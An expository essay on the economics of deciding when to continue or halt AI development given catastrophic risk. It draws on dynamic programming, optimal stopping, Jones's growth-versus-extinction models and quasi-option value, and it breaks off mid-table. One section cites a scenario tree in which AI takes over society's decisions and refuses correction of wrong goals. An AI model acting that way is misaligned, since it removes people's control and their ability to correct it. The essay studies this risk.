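# When present benefits favour continuing a technology's development and long-term catastrophic risk favours stopping it

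## The argument for continuing now and stopping later

Some technologies bring benefits early and may bring catastrophe later. Artificial intelligence is the most debated example today. Current systems already help with medicine, programming and research, but many of the people who build them think far more capable successors could escape human control or cause human extinction. In this debate, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of all or nearly all future value. The economist Charles Jones treated the problem as a question of timing in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asking under what conditions rapid AI progress should continue and under what conditions it should stop.

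AI developers have tended to answer that development should continue now and stop, or slow, if the danger grows. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, is an early full statement of this view by a leading company (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems generally smarter than humans). OpenAI wanted to deploy weaker systems first, so that the company and society could learn from them while the stakes were low. It expected more use of AI to do good on the whole, but said that the balance of upsides and downsides could shift at some point, and then "we would significantly change our plans". In a later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI hoped that empirical safety research would help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei,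 the head of the AI company Anthropic, judged that a pause made little sense in 2023 but that slower progress is necessary now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a halt but promised one if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that safe AI was possible.

The reasoning has four premises, and each leaves a question open.

1. The benefits of continuing exceed the risks today. Whether they do depends on how much catastrophic risk a given benefit can justify.
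2. The danger lies later, with more capable systems. Even so, progress today may bring the dangerous systems closer, so one has to ask whether delay lowers the total risk or raises it, and how much delay is worth its cost.
3. People will notice the danger in time. That depends on how anyone learns about it, by building further or by waiting, and on which observations they agree in advance to act on.
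4. Stopping will then be possible. Rivals, money and dependence on the technology may by then make a halt harder than it is today.

The last two premises are only useful together, because a warning doesn't help a developer who cannot act on it. Even if all four premises hold, delaying an irreversible step can have some value because one may learn something first. Economists call this quasi-option value.

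*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, disputes several of these premises. Alexander imagines an oil company that promises to do everything right once climate change becomes a real threat, and asks whether there is a single, easily noticed point when that happens. Defenders answer that AI, unlike warming, does no harm until some threshold, so a firm may build harmless chatbots now and "start worrying later". Alexander replies that building even harmless chatbots uses up time. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, but after OpenAI's advances they expected it in 2031, which cut the time left for safety research from twenty years to eight. Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted, but the dates matter less than the mechanism: a stage of development can be safe in itself and still leave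 the world less prepared for the next one.

### A rule for every stage

The developers argue for a policy rather than a one-time decision about whether AI development should continue. A policy is a rule for what to do at each later point, given what people have observed by then.

The mathematician Richard Bellman worked out the general theory of such rules in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). One could in principle list every possible sequence of decisions and pick the best, but the list grows unmanageable after a modest number of stages, and the method is close to hopeless where chance affects the outcomes. Bellman noticed that it is enough to know what to do next in whatever situation one is in. He made this precise in the principle of optimality, which says that whatever the first decision was and whatever state it led to, the remaining decisions must be the best ones available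 from that state onward.

A critic cannot defeat the argument just by showing that development would end badly if carried all the way through, because someone can continue today without agreeing to continue tomorrow. But the value of continuing today does depend on what people will do tomorrow. The expected value of everything that follows a step, if later choices are made well, is usually called continuation value. A planner who expects good choices and gets bad ones has overvalued every step before them.

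### Hazard, ruin and discounting

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at any time over a stated period. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how to pace AI, gives the link between them. Add up the hazards over the period to get a cumulative hazard H. The cumulative risk is then

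1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to H = 0.12, which gives a risk of about 11 percent. The risk is below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if it hasn't happened already. The gap between H and the risk widens as H grows. Gan uses an illustrative risk of 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an 18-month full-speed run from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. That corresponds to H of about 1.39, or an average hazard of nearly 8 percent a month.

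For risks stated per period, the equivalent formula is 1 − (1 − r)^N, where r is the risk in each of N periods. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses it to show how a constant risk accumulates over long stretches. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting another ten million centuries, the risk per century must stay below about two in a million. Thorstad objects that writers who quote cumulative figures make enormous changes in risk look tiny and credit the present generation with control over centuries beyond its reach. The point about control also applies to decisions about a technology, because those who decide on the next stage control the risk of that stage, while the cumulative risk also depends on whoever decides after them.

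The effect of a halt also depends on the kind of risk. Gan separates state risk, which builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology, from step risk, which comes from advancing to a new level. A halt removes step risk only while the halt lasts, and a dangerous system already in use remains dangerous.

Catastrophe differs from ordinary loss because no later decision can repair it. Mathematically, it is a state with zero value and no exit. Bellman gave an example in 1954. The owner of two gold mines has one delicate machine. Each time the machine goes into a mine, it either brings out a fixed fraction of the gold there or breaks for good, and the odds differ between the mines. The best rule is to dig where the expected gold from the next attempt is largest in proportion to the chance of breaking the machine. It may therefore be best to leave the richer mine until later, because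 a breakage there would also forfeit the gold in the other one. Bellman warned that such a simple ratio does not work in more complicated problems, but the reason for caution still applies, because a breakage loses everything the machine could still have dug.

Discounting, the practice of giving later benefits less weight, changes the size of that loss. One reason to discount is that nobody may be alive to enjoy the benefits. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that this implies about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years. This kind of discount is a hazard rate, so a model that already includes the hazard would count it twice by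 also applying the discount. The other reason is impatience, a preference for welfare that comes earlier simply because it is earlier, and the rate chosen for it can settle the dispute. A steady benefit of 1 a year for ever is worth 100 at a discount rate of 1 percent but only 5 at 20 percent.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping a technology's development now leaves a future worth 100, and that development could continue through three more stages. Each stage adds 3 to the value of the future if the world survives it, but carries a risk of losing everything: 0.5 percent at stage one, 2 percent at stage two, and 10 percent at stage three.

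| Plan | Chance of survival | Value if the world survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Stop after one stage | 99.5% | 103 | 102.49 |
| Stop after two stages | 97.51% | 106 | 103.36 |
| Complete all three | 87.76% | 109 | 95.66 |

"Continue now, stop later" is the best plan, beating an immediate stop by 3.36. But going one stage too far loses 7.70, more than twice what the first two stages gained, so the plan's value depends on stopping on time.

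With three stages one can simply compare the four plans. With many stages, and with news arriving along the way, one needs the Bellman equation. In words: the value of a situation is the better of two things, what one gets by stopping there, and what one can expect by taking the next step and then choosing well. In symbols:

V(s) = max { S(s), δ · (1 − p(s)) · E[V(s′)] }

Here s is the present situation, including everything known so far, and S(s) is the value of stopping in it. The risk of catastrophe in the next stage is p(s), and s′ is the situation after that stage if the world survives. E is the expectation over the possible values of s′, including what people may have learned. The discount factor δ is 1 in the example. Catastrophe is worth zero, so it adds nothing to the right-hand side.

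One solves the equation by working backwards from the last decision. After two stages, stopping is worth 106 and continuing to stage three is worth 0.90 × 109 = 98.1, so it is better to stop, and the value at that point is 106. After one stage, stopping is worth 103 and continuing is worth 0.98 × 106 = 103.88, so it is better to continue. At the start, stopping is worth 100 and continuing is worth 0.995 × 103.88 = 103.36, so it is also better to continue.

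The example favours the developers' argument by assuming that everyone knows the risks in advance, that a decision to stop takes effect, and that the future after stopping is safe, with no state risk. Another assumption counts slightly against the argument, namely that a catastrophe also wipes out gains people have already enjoyed. If people kept those gains, the three-stage plan would rise from 95.66 to about 96.3, and the ranking would not change.

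### How the short view goes wrong

Now suppose the same planner counts a catastrophe as a loss of 5, roughly the welfare of the next few years. The expected net benefit of stage one is then 0.995 × 3 − 0.005 × 5, or 2.96. For stage two it is 2.84, and for stage three 2.2. This planner would approve any stage with a risk below 37.5 percent, so it approves all three and ends up with the plan worth 95.66, which is worse than never starting.

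This can happen even when the planner estimates both the hazards and the benefits correctly. The calculation leaves out the future that a catastrophe would destroy, and a high enough discount rate has the same effect as forgetting that future. The loss of 5 is the value of the steady stream of benefits above, discounted at 20 percent. A claim that the benefits outweigh the risks "for now" therefore needs a closer look, because the benefits may well arrive now, but the loss from a catastrophe would extend over all later time.

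Judging one step at a time can lead to the best decision, so it is not in itself the problem. The burglar problem, from the theory of optimal stopping (the branch of mathematics concerned with when to quit), closely resembles the example. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on the subject, describes a burglar who gains an average of μ from each successful burglary, succeeds each time with probability β, and loses the whole accumulated haul when caught. The best rule is to retire as soon as the haul reaches βμ/(1 − β). The burglar can follow this rule by comparing stopping now with doing one more job and then stopping, without planning any further ahead.

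The same formula gives the answers above. With a gain of 3 and a risk of 0.5 percent, the threshold is 597, which is above the 100 at stake, so stage one is worth taking. At 2 percent the threshold is 147, still above the 103 at stake, so continuing is still worthwhile. At 10 percent it drops to 27, below the 106 at stake, so the planner should stop.

This one-step test works because each comparison includes the whole haul, which is everything that could be lost. The problem must also be monotone, meaning that once another step is not worth taking, no later development can make it worth taking. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) gives the reason in a model of search. If the net value of one more step can never become positive again after turning negative, stopping immediately is at least as good as any longer plan. The running example meets this condition because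 both the risks and the amount at stake rise.

Without the condition, the one-step test can stop too early. In an example from *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, stopping at once pays 1, stopping a step later pays 0, and stopping a step after that pays 2. Because 1 is more than 0, the test stops at once and misses the 2. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) contains a subtler case, where the test stops although continuing is better, but only because the one-step comparison is an exact tie and the convention is to stop at ties. Something similar could happen with a real technology if a risky stage led to a safe and very valuable one. The remedy is to compare stopping with the full value of continuing at each step, as the Bellman equation does, rather than with the value of one more step.

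Ferguson's chapter shows that going on is optimal whenever the one-step test favours it, whether or not the problem is monotone. But the proof compares stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping, so it assumes that stopping will still be possible after that step. If finishing stage two in the example made stage three unavoidable, the situation after stage two would be worth 98.1 instead of 106, and the best plan would be to stop after stage one. If starting committed the world to all three stages, the best plan would be not to start.

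Even a sound test that includes the future and preserves the option to stop can allow a large cumulative risk. Suppose the starting value is again 100 and the gain is 3, with many stages that each carry a 2 percent risk of losing everything. The burglar's rule is to continue until the total reaches 147, which takes sixteen stages. The expected value rises from 100 to about 107, but the cumulative risk of losing everything is 28 percent.

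## How much catastrophic risk present benefits can justify

The burglar in the last example followed a rule that meant accepting a 28 percent risk of losing everything in return for a series of modest gains. Jones studies the same kind of trade-off for AI, where the gain is economic growth and the risk is that everyone dies. The highest acceptable risk in these models ranges from about 1 percent to more than 90 percent. It depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer, how much less future welfare counts than present welfare, and whether people not yet born count.

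### Growth against extinction

Jones imagines a planner who can run an advanced AI for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a constant extinction hazard δ. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year for ever. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) · N · u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ

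The first factor is the chance of survival. N is the number of people, c₀ is present consumption, and u(c) is utility, the welfare a person gets in a year from consuming c, with death counted as zero. Dividing by the discount rate ρ adds up utility over all future years.

Running the AI a little longer brings more growth and a further chance of losing everything. The planner should go on until the two balance, which happens when

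v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Here u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the US is typically valued at $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. N and ρ affect the gain and the loss equally, so they cancel out, and the discount rate makes no difference in this version.

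Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year, five times the historical American rate, and an invented hazard of 1 percent a year. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so the AI should run until v rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

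| Curvature γ | Running time | Consumption grows by a factor of | Cumulative risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 years | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on. The cutoff is a hazard of about 1.7 percent a year. In this model, curvature determines how long to run the AI but not whether to start it.

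Jones makes two simplifying assumptions that matter here. He treats the hazard as fixed, although some economists argue that growth itself can lower it, and he assumes that growth stops altogether when the AI stops. If the economy would instead grow at 2 percent a year even without the AI, and the planner discounts at 2 percent, the same balancing gives a running time of 30 years under logarithmic utility, down from 40. With γ = 2, the planner should not start at all. This is because extinction would now destroy a richer future, and with γ = 2 the people living in it would also benefit less from the extra consumption.

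### The curvature of utility

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however large wealth becomes. Suppose γ = 2, present consumption is 1, and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. The utility function is then 7 − 1/c, so a year of life is worth 6 today and 7 with infinite wealth. Someone offered infinite wealth at a one-in-seven risk of death should be indifferent, because infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. With γ = 3, the limit is 6.5 and the break-even risk falls to one in thirteen. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune can outweigh almost any risk of death.

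In Jones's second, more realistic model, the economy grows at 2 percent a year without AI, and the planner decides once whether to adopt an AI that brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. If the AI raises growth to 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk is 35 percent with nearly logarithmic utility (γ = 1.01), 4.9 percent with γ = 2 and 1.9 percent with γ = 3. If the AI brings infinite consumption at once, the limits become 93.4, 7.1 and 2.6 percent. So with the two more sharply curved utility functions (γ = 2 and γ = 3), infinite consumption justifies only a little more risk than 10 percent growth does.

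One reason to use a curvature above 1 is that most estimates from people's behaviour fall there. Another is that with γ of 1 or less, a planner offered infinite consumption should accept any risk short of certain extinction, an extreme conclusion that Jones finds unappealing. Values above 1 can still give very different limits. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), a climate-economics study, uses 1.35 as its main value because that is the average economists recommend. With γ = 1.35, Jones's second model gives a limit of about 14 percent for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent, nearly three times the limit with γ = 2.

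The economist Philip Trammell objects to the ceiling itself. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find, correctly, that more horses raise welfare only up to a limit, but they would be wrong to conclude that further growth could add little, because growth also brings new goods. In the abstract of a related paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that growth models which ignore new products typically understate the welfare gains from growth. This is a serious problem for Jones's low limits, since an AI that speeds up invention would presumably lead to many new goods. Welfare may still have a ceiling, but today's goods are a poor guide to where it is.

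### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far lower figures than Jones. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They start with a tree of scenarios. Transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the main decisions in society with probability p₂. After a takeover, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI won't accept correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong. Two of these paths end in catastrophe:

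p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, the total is about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations and ask instead how much risk a planner should tolerate. In their model the growth explosion comes only after a takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow the economy down. Let W₀ be total welfare without a takeover, with growth of 1.75 percent a year, and W_A total welfare after a takeover by an AI that stays on humanity's side. If the alternative is immediate extinction, worth zero, the planner should accept a risk of at most

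1 − W₀/W_A

With a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year after the takeover, the limit is 0.28 percent. It falls to about one in 87,000 with a curvature of 2 and rises to 45 percent with logarithmic utility. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually. Under the first set of assumptions, the planner should accept it only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the hazard instead keeps rising as people consume more, the planner should refuse. They conclude that with curvature above 1, a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

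That conclusion depends heavily on how they value being alive. They set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed for survival, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the limit rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. So the result that rules out all but the safest AI comes from combining a curvature above 1 with a value of life about seventy times the one Jones takes from American data, not from the curvature alone.

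Both papers also use one number, curvature, to describe how people spread consumption over time and to determine how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the same value may not suit both purposes.

### The discount rate

The discount rate cancelled out of Jones's first model, but it can reverse the decision in the second. Suppose that γ is again 2 and that AI immediately brings infinite consumption, with a 5 percent risk of extinction and no effect on ordinary mortality. At an effective discount rate r, a future with infinite consumption is worth 7/r per person alive today. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and the future is worth 7/r − 1/(r + 0.02). Jones uses effective rates of 2 percent and 0.55 percent, which give the following values:

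| Effective discount rate | Without AI | With AI, if humanity survives | With AI, allowing for the 5% risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 325 | 350 | 332.5 | Adopt it |
| 0.55% | 1,233.5 | 1,272.7 | 1,209.1 | Refuse it |

Only the discount rate differs between the rows. Lowering it reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and that risk approaches zero as the discount rate does. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling of 7 anyway, so infinite wealth only gets them there sooner. A patient planner cares much less about that than about losing the long future people would have near the ceiling.

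Patience can also favour taking the risk. With logarithmic utility, the gains from faster growth never level off, and a patient planner gives more weight to those future gains too. In Growiec and Prettner's model with 30 percent growth, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction therefore rises from 34 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent to 88 percent at 0.2 percent. They present this as the general pattern for immediate risks, but in their figures for a curvature of 1.5, the tolerable risk mostly falls as the discount rate falls, from 0.28 percent at a 3 percent rate to 0.08 percent at 0.2 percent. When extinction comes later, patience favours caution even with logarithmic utility. If the AI is certain to cause extinction in year 100, a planner should accept it at a discount rate of 1 percent and refuse it at 0.2 percent.

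Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out what discount rate the risk of death justifies from different points of view. A selfish person should discount the future at a rate equal to the sum of their individual risk of dying and the risk of human extinction. A family line needs to discount only for extinction, because new births can replace members who die, but not if everyone dies.

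They draw from this the awkward conclusion that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will discount the future more, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. This is true of small reductions in the hazard, but not of removing it. Suppose each year is worth 1 and the discount rate from other causes is 1 percent. Cutting an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year by a tenth of a percentage point adds 2.6 to the value of the future, while the same cut to a hazard of 4 percent adds only 0.4. But removing the whole hazard adds 50 in the first case and 80 in the second.

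The case for a further discount for impatience is that people are impatient, and a government should arguably respect that. But their behaviour is a poor guide to the right rate. Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* cites experiments in which adults discount at about 33 percent a year on average, while macroeconomic models typically use about 5 percent. The economists' average in the climate study is 1.1 percent. Many moral philosophers object to any discount for impatience, because a person's welfare matters no less for coming later. The essay *the discount rate is not zero* describes a common compromise, in which future lives have equal worth and the only discount is for the chance that they never exist. At very low rates, however, the far future can outweigh any benefit to people now. In Jones's model, even infinite wealth would then not justify a tiny risk.

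### Longer lives and people not yet born

These limits assume that AI only makes people richer. They rise sharply if it also cures diseases. Jones supposes that AI cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. For an AI that raises growth to 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with γ = 3. The ceiling on utility limits the gain from consuming more in each year, but extra years of life each add their full value.

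Most of the increase comes from a lower effective discount rate, which in this model is the rate of impatience minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of welfare a third more valuable. A planner could then accept a 25 percent risk of losing that stream and be no worse off, even without economic growth. The effect is larger if the planner is more patient. At the lower discount rate that reduced the limit for infinite wealth to 3.1 percent, the limit rises to 91.2 percent if the AI also halves mortality.

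Part of the benefit of longer lives in Jones's model consists of additional people, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed and the population therefore grows faster forever when fewer people die. Jones also gives an example without permanent growth, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction to reach that world.

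In the same model, the acceptable risk depends heavily on whose lives the planner counts. With γ = 2, infinite wealth and an impatience of 1 percent a year, as before, a planner who counts only people alive today would accept a risk of up to 7.1 percent for the wealth alone and 30.4 percent if mortality also halves. If future people count equally and births always match deaths, so that the population stays constant, the limit is 4.8 percent. Halving mortality doesn't raise this limit, because each year lived by someone who would otherwise have died replaces a year lived by someone who would otherwise have been born. If births don't fall when deaths do, the extra people raise the limit to about 52 percent.

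There is a case for counting only the living, since they are the ones who would die in a catastrophe and, from their own point of view, new people would not make up for their deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares them to a patient considering dangerous surgery that could bring many more years of better health. If death is coming anyway, a large immediate risk can be worth taking. The objection is that this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy, because a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind and extinction would not. Jones notes that the models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse. Adopting that view would lower the limits on acceptable risk.

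Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the usual argument from future generations, which counts everyone equally, goes too far. It implies that people alive now should make extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on that, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

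### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with numbers. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

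How much to spend also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, and safety measures could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, if only the interests of people alive today count, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If one future generation as large as the present population also counts, the best amount rises to 29.5 percent.

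A developer who could cheaply remove a third of the risk cannot justify the full 1 percent by showing that the benefits of AI exceed it, because most of those benefits would still be available at 0.67 percent. The cost of removing the risk is the weakest part of the estimate, since Jones has no direct measurements of what safety spending achieves. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of values for the risk, its removable share and the effect of spending. The best amount of safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending achieved too little. Under the other assumptions of the main case, a risk of 0.1 percent would be low enough to make the best amount zero.

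## The value of waiting before a step that cannot be undone

The limits in Jones's models assume that the planner already knows the risk, and the second model also allows only one decision. A real planner may be unsure of the risk and able to postpone the decision. Waiting is then valuable because the planner may learn in the meantime that the step is a mistake.

The three-stage example shows roughly how much waiting can be worth. After two stages, stopping is worth 106, and stage three would add 3 if the world survived it. Suppose the risk of stage three is equally likely to be 0.5 or 4.5 percent, instead of a known 10 percent, and research would settle which. Stage three is worth taking if the risk p is below about 2.75 percent, where (1 − p) × 109 equals 106. The average risk is 2.5 percent, so a planner who looks only at the average should go ahead.

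| Choice after stage two | Value if the risk is 0.5% | Value if the risk is 4.5% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Go at once | 108.46 | 104.10 | 106.28 |
| Learn, then choose | 108.46 (go) | 106 (stop) | 107.23 |

Before counting any loss from the delay, waiting for the research is worth 0.95 more than going ahead at once, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 0.95. This gain is more than three times the 0.28 by which going ahead at once beats stopping, though it is small compared with 106.

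### Why averages lead to too much development

The idea comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann worked out how the idea relates to the value of information.

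*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out a simple version in which a public authority decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development cannot be undone. The authority knows what each choice would bring in the first period but not in the second, because a species living on the land may turn out to be valuable. It learns whether the species is valuable before the second period begins.

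Write P₁ and D₁ for the benefits of preserving and developing in period one, and P₂ and D₂ for the uncertain benefits in period two. Developing now is worth

D₁ + E[D₂]

Preserving now is worth one of two amounts. If no news will come, the authority has to choose for period two on the averages:

P₁ + max{E[P₂], E[D₂]}

If news will come, it can pick the better use in each case as it arises:

P₁ + E[max{P₂, D₂}]

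Quasi-option value is the difference between these two:

E[max{P₂, D₂}] − max{E[P₂], E[D₂]}

The quasi-option value is never negative. In every case, the better of preserving and developing is worth at least as much as either one, so the average of the better choices is at least as high as the average for preserving or for developing. It is strictly higher than both if developing would turn out better in some cases and preserving in others. In the running example, preserving means stopping, which is worth 106, and developing is worth 108.46 or 104.10. The better choices average 107.23, and developing has the higher of the other two averages, 106.28, so the quasi-option value is 0.95.

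Suppose the authority ignores the coming news and replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages. If development looks better on average for period two, the authority will develop at once whenever D₁ exceeds P₁, though it should do so only if the difference is greater than the quasi-option value. Using averages therefore leads to too much irreversible development and, in this model, never too little. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the authority is only maximizing expected benefit. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, have used averages this way.

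A planner who promises to respond to news can still make this mistake. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, compare a planner who fixes the whole plan at the start with one who revises it as news arrives but always assumes that no more will come. Because neither allows for future news, both take the same first step, which can be the wrong one. An AI developer who sincerely intends to follow the evidence can make the same error by judging the next stage on today's estimate of the average risk.

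A partly invented example from Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper shows that the correction can matter even when development looks far better on average. Researchers had found a perennial wild relative of corn in a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico. It resists several viral diseases, and breeders might use it to produce corn that grows back every year. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit, and a benefit of at most $6.82 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.11 billion for development and only $0.76 billion for preservation. The quasi-option value was still $328 million, so development should go ahead at once only if its current-period benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

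There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than the values assigned to the forests' global benefits and growing scarcity. But in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 percent of what people would pay for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents and asked about hypothetical payments.

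### The investor's rule

A company deciding whether to build a factory faces a similar problem, except that the news never stops coming. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with a public project, a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would damage the park permanently, while putting it off leaves the choice open, so the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin. McDonald and Siegel calculated the margin, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the method widely known in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. The rule is to invest as soon as

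V ≥ βI / (β − 1)

V is the present value of the project's benefits if the investor goes ahead today. I is the cost, which the investor can't recover afterwards. V moves up and down at random, with average growth α and volatility σ, which is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. The investor discounts at a rate ρ, which must be higher than α. The number β (not the burglar's chance of success) is the solution above 1 of

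½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − ρ = 0

Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, derive the rule as a trade-off between a larger gain and a later one. Suppose the investor decides to wait until V reaches some threshold V*. The gain will then be V* − I, but nobody knows how long it will take to get there. Averaged over all the possible delays, the discount factor is (V₀/V*)^β, where V₀ is today's value. The investor therefore chooses V* to maximise

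(V₀/V*)^β · (V* − I)

Raising V* by 1 percent lowers the discount factor by about β percent. This offsets the larger gain when V* = β(V* − I), which rearranges to the rule above.

With a discount rate of 5 percent, volatility of 20 percent and no average growth, the equation becomes β² − β − 2.5 = 0, so β is about 2.16. The threshold is then 1.86 times the cost, so a company should not build a factory costing 100 until it is worth 186. If volatility doubles to 40 percent, the threshold rises to 3.3 times the cost. Higher volatility makes waiting more valuable because the company can invest if V rises and decline to invest if it falls. In a special case given by McDonald and Siegel, α is zero and σ² equals the discount rate, so β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost.

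Developers who argue that the benefits of continuing exceed the risks are applying the simpler rule that V should exceed I. In the running example, stage three passes that test at the average risk of 2.5 percent, because its expected gain of 2.93 is about 10 percent higher than its expected loss of 2.65. That margin is far below the investor's 86 percent, though the 86 percent figure does not apply directly to AI. It assumes that V moves roughly like a share price, that the opportunity lasts forever and that nothing bad happens to the investor during the wait. But with AI too, benefits slightly above the expected losses may not justify an irreversible step while useful information is still arriving.

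McDonald and Siegel also consider a project that may suddenly become worthless, for instance because a competitor releases a better product. A yearly chance of this changes the rule as much as an equal increase in the discount rate. In the case above, a 5 percent chance each year lowers the threshold from 1.86 to 1.56 times the cost. Rivals can reduce the value of waiting in this way, and in a race between AI developers they may remove most of it.

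### Two option values

Dixit and Pindyck also used the term option value, and economists disagreed about whether they meant the same thing as Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann. In 1997 Fisher presented a proof that the two concepts are equivalent, which would have allowed environmental economists to use results from the much larger literature on investment. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two generally differ, and Fisher conceded the point that year, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

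That paper illustrates the difference with a factory from Dixit and Pindyck's book. The factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will change to either 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

| Plan | Present value |
|---|---|
| Never build | 0 |
| Build now | 600 |
| Build next year, whatever the price | 545 |
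| Wait, and build only if the price rises | 773 |

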